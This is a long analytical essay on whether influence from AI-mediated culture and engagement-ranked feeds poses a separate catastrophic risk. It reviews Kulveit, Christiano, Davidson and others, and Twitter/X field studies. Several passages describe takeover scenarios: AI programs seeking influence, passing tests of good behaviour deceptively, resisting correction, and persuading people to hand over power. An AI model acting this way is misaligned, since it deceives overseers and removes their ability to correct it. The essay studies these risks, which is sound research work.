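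Kulveit points out that the trade-off fails when a pathogen jumps species. If a virus circulates mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, the trade-off doesn't limit how deadly it is to the second. He fears the same for ideas that spread mainly between AI systems. Their spread depends on how often an AI system passes them on and how long it keeps them, so an idea that is deadly to humans spreads as well as a harmless one.

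People would have some protection as long as they did part of the copying. Suppose that half of an idea's new carriers are people and half are machines, and that each machine passes the idea on to three others. An idea with a harm of 1 then spreads to an average of 2.5 new carriers per carrier, and one with a harm of 16 spreads to 1.97. The average never falls below 1.5, so even the deadliest idea survives, but less harmful ideas still spread faster.

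Kulveit thinks ideas are more likely to persuade people to pour resources into spreading them through AI than to simply tell people to destroy themselves, which he expects few ideas to do. In the model, harm then stays in the top of the fraction because the resources help the idea spread, but disappears from the bottom because machines carry the idea. Spread becomes b√v ÷ μ, which rises without limit as harm increases. An idea with a harm of 16, which died out before, now has a spread of 16.

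This result assumes that people always have more to give and that AI systems can run without them. If the systems still needed human workers or customers, ruining those people would slow the spread, and harm would again be in the denominator.

### Objections to the Xhosa argument

One commenter points out that the Xhosa now number more than 9 million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group, which makes them an odd example of extinction. Kulveit claims that the belief died out, and the people's survival fits the idea of a floor. But the objection weakens the example as a guide to how bad things could get, because a belief that won over most of a society killed a great many people without coming close to killing them all.

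The same commenter says that Kulveit's argument also leads to a false conclusion. Most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, so by his reasoning world culture should have become as hostile as possible to Xhosa survival. Another commenter answers that losing a constraint makes ideas indifferent to people rather than hostile. The model supports this answer, because when harm drops out of the formula, nothing pushes harm up or down.

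Indifference can still be dangerous when resources are at stake, as in the paperclip story. Colonial history gives the argument some support, because ideas that justified taking Xhosa land could spread among settlers without any help from the Xhosa, and the settlers gained from acting on them. Those who predict catastrophe therefore have to explain why ideas that spread between machines would lead anyone to take what humans need.

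Another commenter doubts that they would. Selection among language models should favour whatever the models tend to repeat, which could be strange or trivial and have no effect on how much power they hold. In human culture, how widely an idea spreads can have little to do with whether it helps people. Toxic immortality elixirs remained popular in China for centuries, while handwashing caught on only recently. These examples also suggest that the old floor gave little protection against harms that are slow or hard to trace.

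Another commenter asked for concrete routes to disaster, and Kulveit listed six:

- People come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
- People agree to "upload" themselves, meaning that a computer copies their minds, with unclear results.
- People "merge" with AI in ways that leave them as puppets.
- People plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about the real world.
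- AI-mediated culture gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm.
- Ideologies claim to have solved morality and ask people to sacrifice resources for fairly random ends.

The second, third and fourth routes depend on technology that doesn't exist. The others resemble things people have done before, and Kulveit doesn't explain why they would lead to permanent loss of control rather than ordinary mistakes.

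The commenter who had asked found the list useful but didn't see a crisis in it. The fuller discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* imagines a future in which people own stars. Amy leaves hers to an upload of herself, which changes until it wants things she would have hated. Bob settles happy people around his. Charles does the same but uses his stars efficiently enough to support a hundred times as many people. By that count, Bob's lack of ambition wastes 99 times as much as Amy's mistake. But the comparison adds up happy lives, and people who care more about keeping what humanity already has would consider Amy's loss much worse than Bob's.

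Tom Davidson, quoted by another commenter, objects that people would remain the main consumers of culture. They have strong instincts against dying, and he expects them to own enormous wealth. Ideas that harmed them would therefore lose customers, he argues, and harmful culture passed between AIs would also lose out if people preferred to deal with AIs that were good for them. Kulveit replies that money doesn't protect anyone from memes, because culture helps determine what people want to buy. He adds that changing people's behavior doesn't require superhuman persuasion. The philosopher William MacAskill convinced many people to give away money and change careers, and Kulveit expects advanced AIs to be at least as persuasive.

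Davidson's objection is strongest when applied to obviously harmful ideas, such as an ideology that calls for human extinction, and much weaker when applied to ideas that change what people count as harm.

Social media provides a partial test. One commenter notes that platforms already spread memes without needing the believers to be sane or powerful, so Kulveit's argument should apply to social media too. If social media hasn't been catastrophic, either these dynamics are milder than he fears or AI differs importantly. One possible difference is that people still do most of the copying on social media, so ideas that disable people spread less well. A feed on which programs wrote, shared and read most of the posts would be a closer test. The commenter guesses that the chance of an existential disaster from such memes is about 10% if people have trustworthy AI advisers.

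### Has the takeoff already begun?

In 2022, users of the forum where Kulveit's essay later appeared debated a bolder claim, that an AI takeoff has already begun. A takeoff is a period in which AI rapidly becomes far more powerful than people. On this view, ideologies, conspiracy theories and corporations already behave like misaligned superintelligences, except that they run on human minds. They compete for land, money and attention, and replace people who fail to serve them. For example, the head of a tax-software company who stopped defending complicated tax returns would soon lose the job. Digital AI would only complete the process by removing the need for human bodies. The proposed remedy was for people to rid their own thinking of these influences before trying to align machines.

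The claim extends the word "AI" to things that lack most of what makes AI worrying. As long as ideas depend on human minds, the floor still limits them. Critics also doubted that selection could build anything as sophisticated as a superintelligence, because ideas change so much as people repeat them. As the garbled jokes show, copying errors can cancel an idea's modest advantage, and luck may then determine much of what spreads. Another critic saw no clear connection between what these movements promote and what a misaligned AI would pursue, so restraining the movements might do little to make AI safer.

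Kulveit makes a narrower prediction in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humanity, or that this would be good or inevitable. Leaving aside whether the belief is true, he argues that it might spread because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet want to think of themselves as good. Others dread becoming obsolete, or have learned to expect technology to make life better. Seeing replacement by AI as moral progress removes all these tensions.

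People can assemble such a story from ideas already in circulation. These include the claims that humans are cruel and irrational, that AIs are our children, that the case against racism extends to "speciesism", and that history has a fixed direction. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining these ideas until some version catches on. AI personas may help it spread, since those that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from users. However, developers have reasons to train their models to seem harmless and content.

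The same tensions could produce quite different beliefs. Kulveit mentions "the risk is not that high" and the view that it's better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, and he calls successionism a less common outcome. The theory therefore explains why some comforting story would spread, but not which one. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be more common among them than among otherwise similar people in other fields, which could be tested. He quotes several prominent supporters of successionism but doesn't make this comparison.

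An account of why a belief spreads also doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and argues against it separately. He suggests awareness as a defence, because people who know they are under pressure to find a comforting story may be more suspicious when they encounter one, though he calls this only a "weak antibody". Commenters who tried turning his counter-arguments into slogans soon worried they were escalating the contest.

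### Losses that conceal themselves

Kulveit expects disempowerment through culture to "feel fine" because people will have learned to approve of it. Sahoo (2026) builds a theory on this point in *Memetic Capture*, which defines memetic capture as AI gradually displacing the ways human communities create, select, pass on and contest ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell. People notice when they can't find work or their votes stop mattering, but a change in their values feels to them like a change of mind. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations aren't reliable ways to stop capture, and that governments should review new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them.

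Almost any observation fits this argument, which makes it hard to test. People may be content because they have been captured, and complaints about AI's influence on culture would show only that capture is incomplete. The same reasoning could cast doubt on any change of values that people endorse, including the abolition of slavery. Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the two works he cites for this are from 2014, too early to establish what happened over the following decade.

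Sahoo proposes measuring human influence over culture with an index, a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1: the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work, the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans oversee, the share of social time people spend with other people, and the diversity of AI-made culture compared with human culture. A country with scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, weighted equally, would get 0.55.

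The index would show how much of culture AI had taken over, which people might otherwise miss, but not whether they were worse off. A country whose citizens loved AI-written novels for good reasons would score badly. Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights, and if AI had already shaped what the members valued, they might choose weights that hid the problem. For much the same reason, Sahoo wants the assemblies to start work before capture occurs. He also says his formal results aren't empirical claims. One is that a new kind of AI does no cultural damage while regulators keep it off the market.

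Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by recording what people value before they use a system, then judging the result by those earlier values instead of by people's present opinion of their own values. Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users. Researchers can also compare people who use a system with similar people who don't. Both methods can detect a change that the people themselves haven't noticed, but neither determines which values are better.

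## The dispute over whether the risk is separate

Researchers who worry about AI disagree about how to classify the harm from feeds and fast-spreading ideas. Some treat engagement ranking as an early, mild case of the harm that AI with the wrong goals will cause later. Others expect a catastrophe only from AI systems that seek power, and think people can repair other harms. Kulveit and colleagues believe that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no system sought power. A fourth group considers the harm real but societal, and thinks that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from dealing with it.

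### Feeds as a small alignment problem

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argue that recommender systems already fail at this. They write that companies optimise for clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. An aligned recommender would pursue what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. For example, a user might tell it that she wants to get fit or see more of her friends, and it would adjust its suggestions slightly. Once a month it might show her how she had divided her time between politics, sport and entertainment, and let her choose a different mix.

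Their main argument is that work on feeds would help with more dangerous systems. An AI with general, human-level abilities (AGI) would probably have to learn values from scarce human feedback, understand goals stated in ordinary language, explain its choices and withstand attempts to trick it. Recommender systems need the same abilities. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate these systems, and their many users supply plenty of feedback, so researchers could soon learn which methods work.

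Vendrov and Nixon also estimate that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, equivalent to 100 million people watching around the clock. If aligned systems improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million years of healthy life each year. For AGI they use an estimate of 3 billion such years annually, and guess that solving recommender alignment would reduce the risk by 0.01–0.1%. Multiplying these figures gives another 300,000 to 3 million years, roughly as much as the direct gain. But the 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov writes that he has very low confidence that the numbers mean anything. In a 2021 update, Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't strongly depend on it.

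They made the concession in response to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who also objected to the comparison itself. In his view, the alignment problem concerns systems that act deliberately and plan in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders don't do. One of the authors replied that companies train a small but growing share of recommenders by reinforcement learning, and that these can produce new and complex sequences of actions. Shah thought that most systems trained this way merely repeat what worked in the past, with a few possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which a simple program learned to polarise users before collecting their clicks, suggests that basic planning doesn't take much intelligence, but it doesn't show whether deployed recommenders plan in this way.

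Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that a feed steers society. In the discussion of his *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo suggested that Facebook's feed weakly steers the future towards political polarisation. Christiano compared this to a toaster "steering the world towards more toast". He argued that if divisive posts happen to polarise people, improving the feed's predictions won't make it pursue polarisation over longer periods or by other means. He thought A/B testing came much closer to steering. In these tests, a company tries versions of a feed on random groups of users and keeps the winner. If companies ran them on more people and over longer periods, the tests would push society towards whatever the companies used to choose the winner.

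Shah's objection and Christiano's toaster are both about how the harm comes about. A misspecified objective can still be the cause, even if the software can't plan. Shah's other examples are a bigger problem for Vendrov and Nixon because they cast doubt on the remedy. Suppose a company lets people direct their feeds in ordinary language, and some use it to find examples of how terrible their political opponents are. Polarisation could rise even though these users get what they ask for. Vendrov and Nixon could answer that the users wouldn't want this on reflection. But the company would then have to predict reflective judgments that most users have never made, and Shah warns that a model trained on a few thousand examples of them could go badly wrong on cases it hadn't seen.

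### Christiano's slow failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extends the idea of a wrong target to a whole society, which might lose control by pursuing what it can measure. If a campaign wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because trial and error gives no quick sign of success. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that people can measure over a short period.

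In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people give AI systems proxies for what they care about, and the systems eventually find ways to raise the proxies without providing those things. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. People notice some of this and improve the proxies, but that work becomes too complex for them, so they automate it too, again using a measurable goal. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a consensus that something is.

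This case falls between misspecification and selection. The wrong targets cause the harm, but Christiano told Ngo that competition helps them spread, because organisations with easily measured goals are more successful and so gain more resources. A company that started with a better target might lose to one with a worse target.

Ngo replied that pursuing bad targets also has bad consequences in practice. A firm that maximises this year's revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and a firm that keeps customers only in the short term eventually loses them. He thought easily measured goals would prevail mainly where someone else, such as a politician, might hand out rewards based only on the numbers. Christiano answered that long-term profit, user growth and survival are measurable too. Ngo's examples are of limited use for feeds, because a platform could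 have loyal users and steady profits for decades while making public debate worse, since the damage doesn't appear in its accounts.

They also disagreed about how well people could check AI systems. A developer needs quick feedback to train a system, but can use slower, more careful checks to decide whether to keep using it. For a feed, the quick feedback might be clicks, and the careful check a year-long study of users' lives. Ngo argued that a system trained only on the quick feedback would not have learned to game the careful check, so the check should remain reliable. Christiano expected developers to start training on anything they used for checking. He thought they could quite realistically collect 10,000 examples of plans that had run for a year. A platform that tuned its ranking to improve the results of its long studies would turn its best check into another proxy.

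In the second part of *What failure looks like*, selection acts on AI programs. Developers search among a huge number of possible programs and keep those that score well. A program that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing its job well would lead people to trust it with more. Tests for good behaviour don't solve this, since such a program would have a strong reason to pass them. Christiano doesn't know how often such programs would arise, but considers it very plausible that they would by default. They would behave well until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. The outcome is the same as in the paperclip story, but it doesn't require a single machine to cause it or anyone to choose a foolish goal.

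### Does permanent loss need an AI that seeks power?

Christiano's slow failure doesn't involve extinction until late on, if at all. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, therefore asks what would stop people from correcting it. He suggests five obstacles:

- **Short-term incentives.** A police chief who stopped using a biased but cheap prediction program might see reported crime rise and lose the job.
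- **Lobbying.** Companies that profit from a bad proxy oppose regulation. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- **Ambiguity.** People are better off in many ways, and the numbers they watch are rising.
- **Dependency.** Society can no longer function without the systems.
- **Opposition.** The AI systems resist attempts to change them.

He thinks that incentives, lobbying and ambiguity could make people depend on AI even if some of them foresee trouble, and that dependency and opposition could then make the loss permanent. One of his historical parallels is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rivals had them, and trade with the British was profitable at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

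*My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) prompted a dispute over whether these obstacles are enough. The series of posts treats Christiano's slow failure and power-seeking AI as separate threats, but a commenter objected that the slow failure could be catastrophic only if the AI systems sought power. The commenter argued that dependency explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using AI with bad goals. People may never manage to ban social media, the commenter wrote, but changing it has been fairly easy, giving the example of YouTube, which started out maximising clicks and has since adjusted its recommendations to learn from human feedback.

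The commenter made similar arguments about Clarke's other obstacles. Bad incentives and ambiguity exist today, and there is no obvious reason why they would last for centuries or grow worse. Lobbying by selfish companies is a problem with the people in charge, which better-aligned AI wouldn't solve. Opposition from the AI systems would certainly lock in the failure, but the commenter considered this a form of power-seeking. A second participant agreed and put the remaining harm in the same category as failures of the education system, as a missed chance to do better.

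The YouTube example shows only that a company can change its target when it has a reason to. Facebook's own interests were enough to make it weaken its "bad for the world" model, without any resistance from an AI. That is still far from permanent loss of control, because a government could overrule Facebook or users could leave.

Other researchers think requiring power-seeking adds an unnecessary assumption. Developers already train language models on human approval, which can reward a model for misleading its raters whether or not it seeks power. If that alone could lead to disaster, such a disaster should be more probable than one that also requires a power-seeking model. This argument works for harm in general, but the commenter's point was about permanence, and misleading raters doesn't by itself prevent anyone from replacing the model.

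Christiano himself doesn't entirely separate the two kinds of failure. He told Ngo that the slow failure might become abrupt when people tried to replace the systems and couldn't. It would stay slow only if people were too disorganised to resist, which he considered fairly likely in the worlds where a catastrophe happens.

Tom Davidson makes a similar argument against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds their idea useful but doubts it describes a separate risk. He thinks the convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a small group of people taking power from everyone else. He can imagine all humans losing power even though researchers have solved alignment, but guesses this is ten times less likely than either of those scenarios. He gives reasons for each of the three areas where Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence.

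In the economy, people would stop earning wages but would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax that income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. In politics, the leaders of a few states and companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have few enough rivals to make a deal with them.

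On culture, Davidson accepts that AI will produce most of what people read and watch, and that apps such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses. But he expects people who fall for harmful culture to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. This would replace the old limit on harmful ideas with a gentler and faster one. It would work best on harms that are easy to see in an individual, and less well if a feed made a whole country more hostile, because nobody would be visibly better off for others to copy.

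Davidson also thinks that partly aligned AI might not last long. If AI systems are reasonably honest, millions of them can work on alignment and improve it. If they are dishonest enough to sabotage that work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. In both cases, the partial alignment that gradual disempowerment depends on would disappear. Because gradual disempowerment would be slow, he would rather leave most of the work on it until people can see how it unfolds. Waiting is reasonable if the damage is easy to recognise, but much less so if people come to approve of the change while it is happening, as Kulveit expects.

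Davidson then tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models, and several rival blocs of countries. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to pointless projects of their own and return the rest to their owners. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, such as that AI has a right to its own interests or that the distant future doesn't matter. Honest AI makes companies and governments look bad, so they stop offering it. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, though he still doesn't consider it a major threat. The scenario depends on ideas, because they keep people from fixing a misalignment they could otherwise see.

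### Losing control of obedient systems

Kulveit replied to Davidson that much of their disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what all of humanity would want after careful thought, then gradual disempowerment does require misalignment. But people more often mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if every system met that standard. Davidson disagrees, and said he would then worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

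In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Davidson. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users. People would voluntarily hand over power a bit at a time, and he thinks they would be unlikely to survive long afterwards.

Obedience might not be enough, because it doesn't settle whom the AI obeys. Kulveit expects an AI system that works for a government or company to serve the institution rather than any person in it. He argues that the people nominally in charge of large institutions are often already more like the institutions' servants. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a real say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects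 taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what they are or how the money is spent. Similarly, AI systems might keep collecting income in people's names after those people had lost any control over how it was used.

According to Kulveit, a government's AI systems could serve either the state or its leader. If they serve the American state, for instance, elected officials may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson responded by asking why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people.

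Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose power gently. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they could see what might happen if they resisted. By this analogy, a few violent AI takeovers would come first and other countries would surrender afterwards, which is close to the traditional story of AI catastrophe. The example supports Kulveit's claim that formal authority can become empty, but not his claim that this can happen without a struggle.

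The same commenter thought ideas had played a smaller part. Most of the best writers were commoners, kings and aristocrats read them, and some were sincerely persuaded to share power. AI authors might similarly persuade people to give up power. But Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because nobody on its side was as witty, and AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-written material and their opponents paid for the rest, the commenter thought both sides might still be about equally engaging, and people would choose the side they preferred.

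That depends on how quickly extra resources stop making content more engaging. Suppose a side with a share r of the resources reaches r ÷ (r + k) of the maximum possible engagement, where k is the share needed to reach half of that maximum. The numbers are invented.

| Share needed to get halfway (k) | Side with 1% | Side with 99% | How much more people must prefer the smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|
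| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 17% | 95% | 5.7 times |

A slight preference for human control makes up for a huge difference in spending if engagement levels off early, but if it levels off late, the richer side wins unless people strongly prefer the other side. If Kulveit is right that culture shapes what people want, that preference might also change during the contest.

Kulveit illustrates that last point with Elon Musk, the owner of X. He says that anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan influence what Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson replied that ideas that are bad for Musk have probably reduced his power, and that an idea wouldn't spread far if it kept him constantly on his phone. The example is an anecdote, and neither offers evidence of what changed Musk's mind. The exchange does show that they disagree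 about what protects people. Davidson relies on harm becoming visible and reducing people's influence, whereas Kulveit thinks powerful people can hold on for a long time to beliefs that harm them.

### Harm short of catastrophe

The view that feeds do only societal harm follows from the first objection to Clarke, that people can still change what they dislike. Its supporters can point to the cuts Facebook and X have made to their ranking weights, and to the thin evidence that led Vendrov and Nixon to soften their claims. Some people also think the danger is not new. One reader of Christiano's story argued that humans and companies have always chased what is easy to measure and have usually limited the damage.

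Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, come close to sharing this view. They set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, on AI in general rather than on feeds. They want governments to concentrate on existing harms, such as discrimination, election misinformation and the concentration of power in large companies. They object to calculations that multiply a guessed probability of extinction by a vast number of future lives, because almost any guess then outweighs all present harms. Vendrov and Nixon's comparison of a million years of healthy life with 3 billion illustrates the problem, since both figures rest on guesses.

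Yet Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could become catastrophic. Violations of human rights erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation the world can't deal with threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, though they say it needs empirical research. If each of the three steps after the initial violations had a one-in-three chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 4%. At 80% per step, it would be about 51%. Misaligned AI scenarios also involve a chain of steps, so the comparison depends on evidence about each step, and neither side has much.

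This chain makes it harder to separate societal harm from catastrophic harm. A feed might contribute to a catastrophe by making people worse at handling another danger, such as a pandemic or a war. Bad schools or a failing newspaper industry might do the same, but few people call those catastrophic risks. To classify feeds differently, someone would have to show that they do more damage than the others, or damage that is harder to reverse.

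### What each view predicts

The three tests of distinctness, by cause, path and remedy, divide the views differently.

| View | Cause | Path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds are a small alignment problem | A wrong target | A system pursues its score | A better target |
| Catastrophe requires power-seeking AI | Misaligned goals in a capable AI | AI systems gain power and resist correction | Align capable AI, or keep it under control |
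| Gradual disempowerment is separate | Competition among ideas, companies and states | Many people and AI systems, none of them in charge | Change what wins the competition, or slow it down |
| The harm is societal | Business incentives and weak accountability | Damage to people's rights and to democracy | Regulation and public oversight |

The slow failure Christiano describes has the same cause as the risk in the first row and follows much of the same path as the risk in the third. His remedy is better alignment, but he also expects any country that slows down alone to lose ground to its competitors.

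If Vendrov and Nixon are right, ranking by what people say they value should reduce the harm to society as well as to each user. A feed that satisfied its users on reflection but still made public life worse would be evidence against them. If hostility rose among people who never use the feed, they would find it especially hard to explain this by saying that the feed had the wrong target for its individual users.

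Those who expect catastrophe only from power-seeking AI predict that people will still be able to fix feeds once they decide to. It would count against this view if companies and governments failed for decades to correct a harm that everybody recognised and no AI defended. It would also count against it if people clearly handed lasting power to AI systems because of an idea that had spread from person to person, and the systems had done nothing to bring this about.

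If Kulveit and colleagues are right, harmful ideas can keep spreading even when each AI system does what its user asks. Ideas that do well among AI systems should also differ from those that do well among people, and people's tastes should shift toward what the systems produce. Such ideas should become less popular, if Davidson is right, once people can see the harm they do, at least among people with money and choices.

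If the societal view is right, the damage should be measurable but should level off, or fade when companies change how they rank content. Current evidence is least able to settle the dispute on this point, because modest harm today fits both the societal view and the early years of Christiano's slow failure, in which life looks mostly fine. Only long-term evidence could distinguish the two, such as evidence on whether societies recover after a harmful feature disappears.

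### Why classification is weak evidence

Expert opinion on this dispute is hard to interpret. According to Nanda's series, researchers in one survey narrowly rated the slow failure the most plausible threat. A reader of the draft suspected that it rated highly because it sounds normal, and people tend to find familiar trouble more believable than a sudden takeover. The result also depends on how respondents distinguish the slow failure from power-seeking. The commenter who considered the slow failure a form of power-seeking could have rated it highly while believing that only power-seeking AI was dangerous.

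Organisations also divide up risks for practical reasons. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes her work at Google DeepMind as covering both the safety of current systems and what the company calls "AGI safety and alignment". These categories are based on how advanced a system is, so manipulation could belong to both. An institution might also list manipulation separately because different staff test for it or different laws apply. Such divisions are not evidence about whether manipulation could lead to catastrophe.

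How a risk is classified can also affect its funding. Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They suspect that risks with short, easily modelled causal paths get more attention than those that work through institutions. Researchers seeking funding therefore have some reason to describe a problem as alignment, and critics have some reason to exclude it from that category. If many experts call feeds an alignment problem, their agreement may partly reflect the available grants.

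In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano and a commenter classified a danger differently without disagreeing about how bad it was. The commenter suggested that AI-powered "memetic warfare" might leave all humans effectively insane. Christiano classed this as a different problem from intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. He said that AI would bring many risks, and that he was only trying to describe what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. The commenter considered memetic warfare an extreme case of getting what we measure, since persuasion is easier to measure than truth.

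Both descriptions can be accurate. A program that wins votes for its owner by any effective means is doing what the owner wants, so it is aligned by Christiano's definition. But it is pursuing the wrong target for the voters, and for a society that wants elections to reflect people's considered views. The commenter asked Christiano whether anyone should act differently depending on the category.

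## Field experiments on whether engagement matches what users want

The misspecification argument rests on the assumption that engagement doesn't match what users want in practice. If people would, on reflection, choose the posts they engage with, engagement is a fair proxy for what each of them wants, and any harm to society must have another cause. To test the assumption, researchers ask users which posts they want and compare the answers with what the feed selected.

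### Twitter's feed, judged by its users

Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 and reported it in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The 806 American users they recruited installed a browser extension that copied the first 10 tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The extension covered the screen while it worked, so they didn't read the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown.

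Users then rated about 20 tweets in random order. They judged which emotions each author expressed, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and said how the tweet affected their view of each side.

The chronological feed is a useful baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The difference between the two feeds shows what ranking adds to the effect of the user's choice of accounts.

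| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary between tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets, but more wanted than only 52% of them. The average ranked political tweet would be more wanted than about 43% of chronological ones.

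The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. They made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own.

Users therefore slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but preferred the chronological one for political tweets. Twitter's randomised tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so the feed that kept people on Twitter longer was not the one they said they preferred for politics. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because companies keep the versions that bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

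This study did not give users a different feed to use over time. Users answered right after reading each tweet, so the change in their feelings may not have lasted. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect on dislike of the other party. The Twitter sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

The comparison could also understate the long-term harm from ranking. Authors may have learned to write posts that ranking promotes, and users may follow accounts that ranking first showed them. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one.

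### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. The simulated feed contained the 10 highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. If a user wanted seven tweets, was indifferent to eight and did not want five, the feed would contain the seven wanted tweets and three chosen at random from the eight.

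This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its readers were happier. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same. How readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

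The result supports both sides of Vendrov and Nixon's earlier dispute with Rohin Shah. A better target gave users more of what they wanted, but the result also partly supports Shah's worry that people who control their own feeds will still choose posts that make their opponents look bad. A platform could give each user the posts they want without making politics much less hostile.

The preference for one's own side may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found the opposite. Engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race only on impulse, but favour their own party even when they choose deliberately.

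The small pool of tweets also limits the simulation. Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for users to pick. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The user with seven wanted tweets would also get the three least hostile of the eight that the user was indifferent to. Hostility fell a great deal, and readers did not see more from their own side than before. But the tie-break adds a social goal that no user had asked for.

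Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) took this approach further in an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive conversation. They compared it with an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one, using about 20 million posts over two months and weekly surveys. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

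### X's feed and its users' values

People can answer questions about individual tweets hastily. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked 715 American X users in September and October 2024 what they value in life, and checked whether the feed favoured posts expressing those values. They matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

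Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and posts from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments identified the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

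X's ranking most strongly favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules. It worked against posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

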